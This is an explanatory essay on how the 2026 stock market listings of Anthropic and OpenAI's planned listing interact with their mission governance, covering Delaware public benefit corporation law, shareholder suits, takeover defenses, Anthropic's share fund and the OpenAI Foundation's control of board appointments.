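# How stock market listings interact with the mission governance of OpenAI and Anthropic

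## Basic terms and the events from January to December 2026

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, are American companies that build and sell large artificial intelligence models. Each has a public mission in its charter, the corporation's binding founding document, and each gives a body outside the ordinary shareholders the power to choose directors. At OpenAI that body is a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation, and at Anthropic it is a group of trustees called the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Both companies spent much of 2026 preparing to sell shares to the general public. Anthropic held its sale in November, the largest of its kind on record, and OpenAI has postponed its sale to 2027.

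A stock market listing brings in many new shareholders, most of whom buy for the financial return. How far they can push the company away from its mission depends on the rights attached to their shares.

### Shares, directors and duties

A share is a unit of ownership in a company. It normally carries a vote and a claim on money (part of any dividend, and part of the proceeds if somebody buys the company). But a company can also issue shares with ten votes each, with no votes, or with votes and no claim on money. OpenAI and Anthropic have both used arrangements like these, so a percentage of ownership is a poor guide to who controls either company.

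Shareholders elect a board of directors, usually at an annual meeting, and the board hires and fires the chief executive and approves the largest decisions. If a fund thinks a company spends too much on testing its products for safety, it cannot order the company to spend less, but it can nominate its own candidates for the board and ask other shareholders to vote for them. If enough do, the new directors can change the budget or the chief executive. Where every share has one vote, anyone who assembles more than half of the votes can in time replace the whole board. Few shareholders try this, but directors know that they could. The Foundation and the Trust limit shareholders' ability to change a company through board elections.

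Directors also owe a fiduciary duty, the legal duty of someone who looks after other people's property. Under the law of Delaware, where both companies are incorporated, directors must inform themselves before they decide and must put the corporation and its shareholders ahead of their own interests. Shareholders can sue over a breach, though judges rarely second-guess a business decision that informed and disinterested directors made in good faith. In a conventional corporation, directors must serve the shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of those the company affects, and a stated public purpose.

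An initial public offering (IPO), or listing, is a company's first sale of shares to the general public, after which the shares trade on an exchange such as Nasdaq. Before an IPO, a company raises money in private rounds from investors it chooses. To go public, it must register with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) by filing a document called an S-1. The prospectus, the part of the S-1 that goes to investors, must describe the company's business, finances, risks and voting arrangements. The company may first submit a confidential draft so that SEC staff can review it before competitors see the numbers. Investment banks, called underwriters, then gather orders, agree on a price with the company and resell the shares.

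The company keeps the money from this first sale, except for what goes to existing holders who sell their own shares in it. Later trades move money between investors. The share price still matters to the company because it pays employees partly in shares and may want to sell more shares later. The company also can no longer choose its owners. Anyone with a brokerage account can buy shares, including funds that specialize in pressing boards for higher returns.

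### How the two companies are set up

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise capital. In a restructuring announced on 28 October 2025, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the subsidiary became OpenAI Group PBC. Their shared mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the work people do, benefits all of humanity. The Foundation appoints the directors of OpenAI Group through a special class of stock. It also owns about 26 percent of the company, slightly less than Microsoft's 27 percent, so it has a financial interest in the business it oversees.

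Anthropic is a PBC with no nonprofit parent. Its stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of Anthropic's directors. The shares Anthropic sold to the public carry one vote each, and several other classes of shares have different voting rights.

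### The reports of January 2026 and the first doubts

On 29 January 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was preparing to list in the fourth quarter of the year (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Preps Fourth-Quarter IPO and Builds Out Finance Team*). The company was holding informal talks with banks and had hired a chief accounting officer and an executive to handle investor relations. The newspaper described OpenAI as "accelerating its plans" because of competition with Anthropic (quoted in OODA Loop, *OpenAI Plans Fourth-Quarter IPO in Race to Beat Anthropic to Market*). According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *OpenAI planning IPO for late 2026, fears Anthropic might go public first*, OpenAI's executives worried that Anthropic would list first, and Anthropic had told its financial partners that it was open to an IPO by the end of 2026.

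The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that Anthropic had already hired the law firm Wilson Sonsini to prepare for a listing, though a spokesperson quoted in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic explores IPO plans as it contends OpenAI* said the company had not decided when or even whether to go public. Reuters had reported in October 2025 that OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, was aiming for a 2027 listing. The fourth-quarter date, which OpenAI later gave up, was therefore earlier than Friar's target.

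Both companies planned to list because they needed money. OpenAI had reportedly committed to spending $1.4 trillion on data centers by 2033, had raised about $64 billion and expected no profit before 2030 (Nolan, 2026, *A reported OpenAI IPO later this year may test investor tolerance*). Anthropic hoped to break even in 2028. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a podcast, "Am I excited to be a public company CEO? 0%," but acknowledged that OpenAI needed a great deal of capital and would at some point "cross all of the shareholder limits" (Rogelberg, 2025, *Sam Altman says he's '0%' excited to be CEO*). US law requires even a private company to start public reporting once it has enough registered shareholders, usually 2,000, so OpenAI would eventually have had to disclose its accounts even without a listing.

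Early commentary focused on cash and mostly mentioned the mission in passing. Nolan wrote one sentence about it, saying that shareholders would want to see quarterly results and that this could "potentially complicate" OpenAI's aim of building safe and beneficial AI. For example, if a company held back a model for another two months of safety testing, that quarter's results would show the lost revenue but not the accident that the testing prevented. Altman had also wondered whether the short-termism of public markets suits a developer of general-purpose AI, according to City AM's *OpenAI, SpaceX, Anthropic*. At this stage, the concern was a conjecture about public markets in general, and nobody had yet linked a particular safety decision to it.

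In early February, Axios' *AI arms race approaches IPO reckoning* (2026) attributed the pressure on Anthropic to customers who wanted fewer limits. It described the company's safety-first stance as both its "strongest differentiator" and its "biggest constraint", citing a large Pentagon contract at risk over disputes about surveillance and autonomous military use. Because this pressure existed before Anthropic had any public shareholders, it is hard to credit or blame the listing alone for what the company does after going public.

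Other commentators questioned whether the mission bodies still had any real power to lose. In February, Fortune (2026) quoted Alnoor Ebrahim, a management scholar at Tufts University, as saying that OpenAI's restructuring and revised mission statement signaled that it was "making its profits a higher priority than the safety of its products". According to a version of the argument from The Fletcher School, the Foundation's 26 percent stake means that it gave up nearly three-quarters of its control.

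This confuses a share's economic rights with its voting rights. The 26 percent is the Foundation's claim on OpenAI's value. Its power to appoint directors comes from the special stock, so an IPO that cut the 26 percent to 20 would not change that power. This distinction does not answer Ebrahim's broader worry that a nonprofit with a very large financial interest may start to think like an investor.

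### From the first drafts to Anthropic's public filing

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1, which gave it "the option to go public" once the SEC had finished its review. On 8 June, OpenAI announced that it had "recently" submitted a draft of its own, and explained, "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it." The statement, quoted in Wealth Professional's *OpenAI files IPO registration, but don’t expect market debut to be imminent*, added that a listing might take a while because there were "things we want to do that are likely easier as a private company", which OpenAI did not name.

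As stock offerings became a real prospect, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested that Anthropic's duty to balance profit against its mission "could cause some investors to discount the stock". It treated this as a bigger issue than OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. The comparison is lopsided because OpenAI Group is also a PBC, in addition to having the Foundation.

Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, was more concerned about OpenAI. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had let the 2025 restructuring go ahead in return for 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, considers the most important concession to be the one that requires directors to consider only the mission in decisions on safety and security. Fried told Fortune (2026) in June that if this structure made it hard to list at a reasonable valuation, he would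 not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement. In that scenario, investors would not need to win a vote, because their unwillingness to pay a reasonable price would lead OpenAI to ask for looser terms before it sold any shares to the public.

OpenAI's IPO date then slipped in stages. In August Friar told staff that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027", or sooner if growth held up, according to a CNBC report relayed by Dina (2026) in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*. She called the IPO "another fundraise" and pointed out that the $122 billion OpenAI had raised in March let it choose when to list. On 12 September Altman ruled out 2026, telling Fortune that it "would be an ill-advised moment to go public". Within days OpenAI was considering another private round. Investors had proposed a $1.2 trillion valuation, but OpenAI thought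 it was worth at least $1.5 trillion, according to financial press reports relayed by Dina (2026) in *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation*.

Anthropic continued towards a listing and filed its S-1 publicly on 26 October (Anthropic, 2026), nearly five months after the confidential draft. The filing describes the Trust, the share classes and the company's risks, and Anthropic is legally liable for that account. OpenAI's draft remains confidential, so outsiders know its structure only from its own statements, its agreements with the two attorneys general and the press.

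### What Anthropic sold, and to whom

Anthropic priced the offering on 18 November at $83 a share, above its proposed range. The SEC declared the registration effective the same day. Trading began on Nasdaq on 19 November under the symbol ANT, and the sale closed on 20 November. The shares ended their first day of trading at just over $97, 17 percent above the offering price, on a day when US stock indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

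Sources give two correct figures for the proceeds of Anthropic's IPO, one without the shares sold under the underwriters' option and one with them. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) gave $81.3 billion for the 980 million shares in the basic offering, a record that passed the $75 billion SpaceX initially raised in June. The underwriters also fully exercised their option on another 147 million shares, 15 percent more. This brought the total to 1,127,000,000 Class A shares and about $93.5 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026). Existing shareholders sold about 24 million of those shares, so about $91.6 billion went to the company.

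Alongside the public offering, Anthropic privately sold 313 million shares at the same price, for about $26.0 billion. The buyers were the chip and cloud computing companies AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft and Nvidia, and TSMC Partners, an affiliate of the chipmaker TSMC. They received Class N stock, which has the same economic rights as Class A but no general vote, so the purchase gave them no say in ordinary board elections. More than a fifth of the $119.5 billion that investors paid in total therefore came from the industry that supplies Anthropic's computing power.

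At $83 a share, Anthropic was worth roughly $1.5 trillion, counting shares that employees and others have yet to receive, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). A private round announced on 28 May had valued it at $965 billion. The public bought about 6 percent of the company by value. Investors accepted the governance structure, though some people had feared they would not. It is harder to tell whether they paid less because of it, since there is no similar company with an ordinary board to compare, and a small supply of shares in a famous company can by itself keep the price high.

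### OpenAI's timetable in December

On 4 November, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, repeated that the company would be ready to list in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). On 1 December, the Financial Times reported a narrower window, the first half of 2027. Altman had already given up on a 2026 listing in September, but some coverage, including EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026), presented the December news as a new delay from 2026.

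The newer part of the report was that OpenAI had lowered its targets for the private round. It had wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but was now seeking up to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion and had extended the deadline for investors to join. Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026) says about $11 billion had arrived by early November, and compares OpenAI's reported third-quarter operating loss of $13.5 billion with Anthropic's $567 million. Neither outlet names the Foundation's control as a reason for the weak demand, and losses on that scale may be reason enough. Still, Fried's prediction was about a company that struggles to get the valuation it wants, and OpenAI is closer to that position than it was when he made it.

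## What a public benefit corporation owes its shareholders and the public

Anyone who bought Anthropic shares in November became part-owner of a public benefit corporation (PBC), as will anyone who buys OpenAI shares if they reach the market in 2027. The first page of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) discloses this and states the public purpose in the company's charter. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) points out that the motto "Don't be evil", featured in Google's 2004 prospectus, had no legal force. The purpose in a Delaware PBC's charter does, though how much depends on who can sue the directors and how closely a judge would examine their decision.

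### The duty to balance

Delaware created the public benefit corporation (PBC) on 1 August 2013, according to a guide from the legal publisher Practical Law (2020). The rules are in sections 361 to 368 of the state's corporation law. The current text, the Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations*, defines a PBC as a for-profit corporation that intends to produce a public benefit and to operate responsibly and sustainably. Its charter must name at least one specific public benefit. The law defines "public benefit" very broadly, as any positive effect, or reduction of a negative effect, on people or interests other than stockholders in their role as stockholders.

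The board's main duty, set out in Section 365, is to manage the company in a way that balances the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of those the company's conduct materially affects, and the specific benefit in the charter. The section does not weight or rank these three interests. Suppose late tests suggest that a finished model might help people break into computer networks, and waiting three months to release it would cost $5 billion in sales. The board may wait, or it may release the model with extra monitoring, but either way it must consider the people put at risk, the mission and the stockholders.

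Under the same section, a director satisfies the duty to stockholders and the corporation if the decision was informed and disinterested, and was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". In the example, a director who has read the test results and the sales forecast and has no private stake in the outcome would probably meet this standard with either choice, because sensible people could defend both.

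Two further rules make personal liability unlikely. First, owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest over balancing. Without that rule, a plaintiff could challenge every profitable decision by a director who holds shares, as most directors of technology companies do. Second, unless the charter says otherwise, a director without a conflict who fails to balance properly has not acted in bad faith or disloyally. This matters because Delaware lets companies shield directors from damages for carelessness but not for bad faith or disloyalty. A court could still order the company to change course, but the directors would rarely pay anything themselves.

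The duty therefore permits much more than it compels. A board that spends heavily on safety has a strong defense against stockholders who wanted the money. A board that cuts the same spending has nearly as strong a defense, provided it thought about the consequences first. (OpenAI's directors face a stricter rule on safety and security decisions, in which they may consider only the mission.)

Anthropic's founders believe that safety and commercial success go together, and that the company can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales, as its lawyers explained in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). They may be right, but this belief makes the boundary even harder to find. A board that holds it can sincerely describe almost any commercial decision as serving the mission, and a judge applying section 365 would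 have little reason to disagree.

### Ordinary corporations, charities and B Corps

Directors of an ordinary corporation have traditionally had a duty to maximize stockholder value, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* (2013). In practice, a board can still pay for safety testing, give to charity or raise wages if it can say that the company will profit in the long run, and judges seldom ask for proof. Directors run into legal trouble when they admit that they are not trying to make money for the stockholders.

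The founders of Craigslist, the classified advertising site, ran it largely as a community service. eBay bought a minority stake in 2004 and launched a rival classifieds site in the United States in 2007. In January 2008 the founders responded with a "poison pill", which issues large amounts of cheap new stock if an unwanted buyer accumulates too many shares. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), Delaware's Court of Chancery struck the pill down. It held that directors of a for-profit corporation could not use such a defense to protect a policy of not maximizing the company's value for its stockholders. Delaware passed its public benefit corporation statute three years later, and directors of a public benefit corporation can make the argument that failed for Craigslist.

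A charity has no owners. It cannot distribute its surplus to investors, and a state attorney general can go to court if its directors misuse its assets. A PBC pays taxes and can pay dividends like any other company, and the PBC statute gives the attorney general no role in enforcing the directors' duty to balance shareholder and public interests. The attorneys general of California and Delaware can supervise OpenAI because its Foundation is a charity and because of the promises they obtained in 2025. Anthropic is not controlled by a charity and has no comparable public supervisor.

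People also confuse PBCs with "B Corps". A B Corp is a company certified by B Lab, a private nonprofit that assesses businesses against social and environmental standards. PBC status is a legal form that doesn't require B Lab's certification. The online marketplace Etsy was certified when it went public in 2015, but it was an ordinary corporation. B Lab wanted its certified companies to adopt a legal form that protected their commitments. In 2017, after activist investors had bought shares and the board had replaced the chief executive, Etsy let its certification lapse instead of becoming a PBC. It didn't need a stockholder vote to do so, because the certification had never been part of its charter.

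### Who can sue over the balance

Anthropic's charter names humanity as the beneficiary, but members of the public cannot sue to enforce it. Under section 365, directors owe no duty to people merely because they have an interest in the public benefit or are affected by the company's conduct. If criminals used a model to shut down a hospital, the hospital could try an ordinary claim, such as negligence, but it could not ask a court to find that the board had struck the wrong balance between safety and revenue. Employees, customers and campaign groups are in the same position, as the writer jeanne-s notes in an essay on the two companies' governance.

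Section 367 allows only stockholders who own enough shares to bring such suits. In a private company, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2 percent of the outstanding shares. In a company listed on a national exchange, they need either 2 percent or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. The $2 million threshold is the lower one for any company worth more than $100 million, which includes almost every listed company.

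Anthropic's listing cut the minimum stake needed to qualify by a factor of nearly 10,000. Before the listing, a holder needed 2 percent of the company, worth about $19.3 billion at the $965 billion valuation of its last private round. Now $2 million in stock is enough, or about 24,100 shares at the offering price of $83. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) gives a closing price of $88.91 on 20 November, which lowers the number to about 22,500. Holders can also pool their shares, so a hundred people with $20,000 each would qualify.

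Before the listing, the shareholders most likely to meet the threshold alone were very large investors with business reasons to stay on good terms with the company. Zinner puts Amazon's stake after the offering at 14.6 percent and Google's at 13.4 percent, and both sell Anthropic computing power. Their Class N stock has no general vote, but the threshold in section 367 is based on shares and their value, not votes, so they appear to keep the right to sue. jeanne-s argues that the only people who can enforce the mission have strong financial reasons not to. That described Anthropic well as a private company, and it still fits OpenAI's outside investors, who would need about $25 billion of stock to meet the threshold alone at the valuation OpenAI is now seeking. It is less convincing for a listed company, where a foundation, a wealthy individual or a group of employees could hold $2 million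 of stock and care more about the mission than the investment.

The OpenAI Foundation's 26 percent stake is well above the threshold for bringing a balancing suit. On the wording of section 367, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust probably could not bring one itself, because its special shares carry no claim on the company's profits and presumably have no market value. The Trust can still change Anthropic's directors.

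A lower threshold also makes it easier for profit-minded stockholders to sue. Stockholders' financial interests are part of the balance, so an investor who thinks Anthropic is giving up too much revenue for the sake of caution can sue under the same section, with the same $2 million in stock. There is no test of motive, so a competitor could buy the stock in an afternoon and sue, claiming to act for humanity's benefit.

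Profit-minded and mission-minded shareholders formally have the same right to sue, but the economics of litigation probably favor the profit-minded. Shareholders' lawyers usually work for a share of what they win, and a fall in the stock price gives them a measurable loss to claim. A board that neglects safety may cause stockholders no loss until something goes badly wrong, and a court order for more testing produces no money for a lawyer to share. A mission-minded plaintiff would therefore need to pay for the case, and might do so mainly in the hope of making internal documents public.

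Plaintiffs on either side would then face section 365, which protects informed and disinterested directors. If they bring a derivative suit, meaning one on the company's behalf, they must also have owned stock at the time of the decision they are challenging. Somebody who first bought Anthropic shares in November could not bring such a suit over a model release from the summer. Open Casebook's *Public Benefit Corporations* notes that section 327 of the corporation law sets no minimum holding for derivative suits in an ordinary corporation. The minimum for PBCs applies only to suits over how directors balance competing interests, so the owner of a single PBC share can still sue over other wrongs, such as self-dealing. Securities fraud suits, which concern false statements to investors, follow separate rules.

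Any forecast of a balancing suit's outcome is partly guesswork, and jeanne-s calls the outcome unclear for both OpenAI and Anthropic. *eBay v. Newmark* shows how Delaware judges treat an ordinary company's directors who put a mission first, but not how little weight a PBC's directors may give theirs. The text of section 365 suggests that a plaintiff would have the best chance against a board that never discussed the mission, or whose members stood to gain personally. It would be much harder to win against a board that made a bad decision but kept careful minutes.

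### A takeover bid

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at UC Berkeley, uses Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter to explain the purpose of the PBC form. He told ABC News that even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to police public debate, refusing his offer would have breached their fiduciary duties, because it was so far above what their advisers thought the company was worth. If Twitter had been a PBC, its board would also have had to consider the users and the public purpose.

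Gadinis's example somewhat overstates how helpless an ordinary board is. Twitter's directors adopted a poison pill the day after Musk made his offer public, and accepted the offer of $54.20 a share ten days later. Delaware's courts have sometimes let ordinary boards keep refusing a generous bid. In 2011 the Court of Chancery allowed Airgas to keep its pill against a rival's offer that many Airgas stockholders wanted to accept. The board had concluded in good faith that the company was worth more than the offer.

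An ordinary board must justify a refusal to sell by the company's value, and once it has decided to sell control for cash, it must seek the best price reasonably available. PBC status should matter most here. Suppose two buyers bid for an AI developer. One offers $100 a share and plans to disband the team that tests models for dangerous abilities. The other offers $90 and promises to keep it. An ordinary board that took the $90 because it preferred the second buyer's plans would probably lose in court. A PBC's board could take the $90 and explain that keeping the safety team was worth the difference to the people the company's models affect. That explanation would be harder to believe at $50, and the statute doesn't specify how low the price can go before no person of sound judgment would agree.

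The PBC's board could also accept the $100. Section 365 requires directors to consider the mission but lets them decide that the price outweighs it. When Musk tried to withdraw from buying Twitter, its board sued to make him complete the purchase at the agreed price. Directors who wanted to sell would have done much the same under a PBC charter, though they might also have recorded in the minutes that they had considered the effect on public conversation.

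Anthropic's share structure is a stronger barrier to a hostile bid than its public benefit duty. The founders' company holds 50.1 percent of the general vote through its Class F share, so a bidder who bought every Class A share would still have a minority of that vote.

### Giving up the status

A board that no longer wants the balancing duty can propose that the company stop being a PBC. For several years before 2020, a company needed the votes of two-thirds of its stock to become a PBC or to stop being one. This requirement was in section 363, which the Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) listed under the heading "Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights". Appraisal rights let a stockholder who objects to a change demand cash for their shares at a value set by a court. The original act of the Delaware General Assembly gave these rights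 to stockholders who objected to an ordinary company becoming a PBC, so a conversion could become expensive if many objected.

The 2020 amendments removed all of this. Section 363 now only prevents PBCs from merging with certain nonprofits. A company can drop PBC status if its board proposes a charter amendment and holders of a majority of the voting power approve it, unless the charter requires a larger majority. *AI Governance*, from the investment firm Variant, treats the simple majority as a main reason why PBC status alone does not bind a company, and it is right about the default rule. The amendments made it easier both to become a PBC and to stop being one, and a company with widely held shares could do either in one season of stockholder meetings.

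At Anthropic, public shareholders could not change the mission alone. The board would have to propose the change, and the Trust's directors are to form its majority. The founders' 50.1 percent would also be enough to block it. These obstacles come from Anthropic's own charter, so they would protect the mission to the same extent if Delaware had never created the public benefit corporation.

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, had registered in Nevada as a benefit corporation, that state's equivalent of a public benefit corporation. It gave up the status in 2024, while it was still private, without announcing the change publicly. A listed company could hardly do this quietly, since it must send its stockholders a public proxy statement before they vote. A listing therefore adds a modest protection by making such a change public.

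### Earlier listed companies

PBCs have a short record on the stock market, and none of the listed companies resembles a leading AI developer. ABC News names the eyewear company Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software company Veeva Systems, all far smaller than Anthropic or OpenAI. Veeva is the most informative example. It went public in 2013 as an ordinary corporation, and its stockholders voted to make it a PBC in 2021, soon after Delaware lowered the vote required for the change. ABC News reports that shareholders generally dislike PBCs because the form shifts power to the board. Veeva's vote is weak evidence against that, since insiders held stock with ten votes a share.

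Lemonade listed in 2020 at $29 a share, rose above $150 early the next year and traded below $20 by the middle of 2022. Warby Parker opened at about $54 in September 2021 and had fallen by more than two-thirds by the end of 2022. Fast-growing, unprofitable companies of every legal form fell sharply in the same period as interest rates rose, so these prices are weak evidence of what investors think of a balancing duty. Both companies were able to list as PBCs, but that status did not prevent their share prices from collapsing.

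*Can AI governance survive the public markets*, from the technology firm SoftwareSeni, cites as a precedent Once Upon a Farm, a small children's food company whose S-1 discusses the tension between public benefit and shareholder value. It claims that no PBC has yet had to defend that balance at the scale of a public company, but this overlooks Veeva, a PBC worth tens of billions of dollars. A more serious problem with all these precedents is that companies selling glasses or fruit purees rarely have to choose between a large part of their revenue and the safety of strangers. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that the real test comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly", and so far it has mostly cost Veeva and the others little.

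### Who measures the benefit

At least every two years, a PBC must give its stockholders a statement on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of those it affects. Section 366 requires the statement to include the board's objectives, the standards it has adopted to measure progress, objective facts based on those standards, and an assessment of whether the company succeeded. The board therefore assesses the company against objectives and standards that the board itself chose. A charter or bylaws may require the company to issue the statement annually, publish it or use an outside standard, but the statute requires none of these.

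Anthropic's board could measure the company's public benefit in very different ways. It might count published safety papers and the nonprofits with discounted access to Claude, or it might count serious misuse incidents, the share of dangerous requests that a model refuses, and the releases delayed because a test went badly. Either set of measures could fill the statement with accurate facts, but the first would rise almost automatically as the company grew, while the second could make it look bad. Experts who spoke to ABC News said that Anthropic's mechanisms leave it wide leeway over how to measure its benefit to society. Kreps added that people in Silicon Valley inhabit "echo chambers" in which they sincerely believe their work is good for humanity. A board that shared this belief could rate the company highly without being dishonest.

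Anthropic's stated purpose has also changed. Under its 2021 charter, which Willison (2026) quotes, the company was to develop AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions refer to humanity's long-term benefit. The newer wording suits a cautious developer better, because withholding a model may well benefit humanity in the long term but is hard to describe as a technological improvement. It is also harder to check, because long-term benefits do not appear within a two-year reporting period.

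Variant complains that the benefit statement stays private and that no outside body has to review it. A listing largely resolves the first complaint, because a document sent to every stockholder of a listed company will not stay secret for long, but it does not add a requirement for outside review.

In October, a week before it published its S-1, Anthropic committed 5 percent of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). The board may add another 2 percent each time the company's value rises 50 percent above a set baseline. At the IPO valuation of roughly $1.5 trillion, 5 percent would be worth about $75 billion. If that valuation were also the baseline, a rise to $2.25 trillion would let the board raise the stake to 7 percent, worth about $157 billion.

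Anthropic's planned 5 percent share fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay particular groups directly, such as workers who lose their jobs to AI. Work with both public and commercial value, including safety research, stays inside the company. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026), Anthropic says the fund and earlier pledges would together commit roughly 20 percent of its shares to public benefit. When Anthropic announced the plan, it had not disclosed who would oversee the fund or receive the money.

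Oversight of the fund matters because it is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. Anthropic says it chose this form over a tax-exempt charity so that it could switch between different kinds of giving, and it has ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political donations. A charity would be less flexible, since it would face restrictions on payments to people who are not in need. But it would also have directors with a legal duty to its purpose, annual public filings and an attorney general overseeing its assets. Because Anthropic controls the subsidiary, a future management could slow or redirect the giving unless binding terms prevent it.

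The fund has a more basic weakness as a measure of Anthropic's stated purpose, because it measures how much stock the company has set aside, while the charter is about developing AI responsibly. The fund would double in value if Anthropic released a model too early and its share price doubled, and would shrink if Anthropic held the model back and the price fell. A benefit statement could therefore use accurate figures and still report the year of the early release as the better one for the public.

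## How the OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI's board

The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, controls OpenAI by appointing its directors through a special class of stock, so investors who buy shares in a 2027 listing will not elect the board. The Foundation can also block some decisions because of promises that OpenAI made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025. Anthropic's planned share fund, by contrast, will be a subsidiary that the company controls.

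### The October 2025 restructuring

Before the restructuring, the nonprofit managed OpenAI's for-profit business directly. Investors' profits were capped, and anything above the caps belonged to the nonprofit. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to replace this arrangement with a new public benefit corporation that would run the business. The nonprofit would make grants in areas such as health care, education and science, and would have no more influence over the company than any other minority shareholder.

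The plan had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who both supervise OpenAI's nonprofit because it is a Delaware charity with assets in California. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries. In OpenAI's case these are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened her review in October 2024. Her California counterpart, Rob Bonta, investigated the plans for about a year and a half, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025). OpenAI gave up its first plan in May 2025, and the version it completed on 28 October left the nonprofit in control.

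Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) calls the result much better than the first plan but worse than the old structure. The nonprofit no longer manages the business, and it gave up its claim to profits above the caps. It also lost the power to keep artificial general intelligence (AGI) off the market if it thought that best for humanity. It had that power because Microsoft's license to OpenAI's technology used to exclude AGI. Tyler Whitmer, a litigator who works with the coalition, called the change a "poignant loss" in an interview for 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI* (2025).

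### Class N stock and the Foundation's stake

The Foundation appoints directors through its Class N common stock. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* with OpenAI (2025) gives the Foundation's board the "sole power and authority" to appoint the company's directors as long as the Foundation holds this stock. The Foundation's board can also remove them. Anthropic has Class N shares too, but they have no general vote.

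Shareholders have no vote on the Foundation's own directors, who choose their successors. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, call such directors "agents without principals". That description is a little too strong for OpenAI, because an attorney general can take a charity's directors to court.

The Foundation also owns ordinary shares in OpenAI, which made up 26 percent of the company and were worth about $130 billion when the restructuring closed. By June 2026, after OpenAI's March fundraising, the stake was roughly 25 percent and worth more than $200 billion, according to WIRED's *OpenAI Confidentially Files for IPO on the Heels of SpaceX and Anthropic* (2026). In September, Not For Private Gain put the stake's value at close to $200 billion, which would be 23 or 24 percent of the company at its $852 billion valuation. At the $1.25 trillion valuation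 OpenAI is now seeking, a quarter of the company would be worth a little over $310 billion.

If the Foundation sold all these shares after a listing to pay for medical research, it would give up its claim on OpenAI's future value but would still appoint every director. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, Aguilar and Bracy (2026) present this as a danger to investors, since a controller with no money in the company loses nothing when the share price falls. They belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labor and philanthropic groups. The same arrangement helps the mission, because the Foundation can sell shares to fund its grants without weakening its right to appoint directors.

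Issuing new shares would reduce the Foundation's percentage stake but would not end its control unless those shares carried votes on directors. OpenAI needs the Foundation's written approval to create stock with such votes, except for Class B stock, which it may issue without approval in an acquisition or "similar transaction." The agreement does not specify Class B's voting rights. An IPO is not an acquisition, so OpenAI would probably need the Foundation's consent to sell the public any shares that carry votes on directors.

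The agreement gives the Foundation the sole right to appoint directors, but not the sole right to remove them. OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation, which Not For Private Gain examined, also lets shareholders remove a director by a two-thirds vote. Without the Foundation's support, shareholders can remove at most a third of the board in any twelve months.

The Foundation's ordinary shares help it block the removal of a director. If every share has one vote and the Foundation opposes the removal with 25 percent, removal needs the votes of about 89 percent of the remaining shares. Microsoft, which held about 27 percent at the time of the restructuring, could then stop the removal by not voting. If the Foundation had sold its stake, two-thirds of the other shareholders' shares would be enough. A sale would therefore make individual directors easier to remove, but the Foundation would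 keep its power to appoint directors, including replacements. Investors could remove a director for being too cautious but could not install one of their own.

### Decisions about safety and security

For most business decisions, OpenAI's directors have the ordinary balancing duty of a public benefit corporation. The California Department of Justice obtained a stricter rule for "safety and security issues related to the OpenAI enterprise". On these issues, the mission is the only thing directors may take into account, and they must disregard stockholders' financial interests along with all others. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's chair, Taylor (2025), had promised only that the mission would always guide safety decisions, in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC*.

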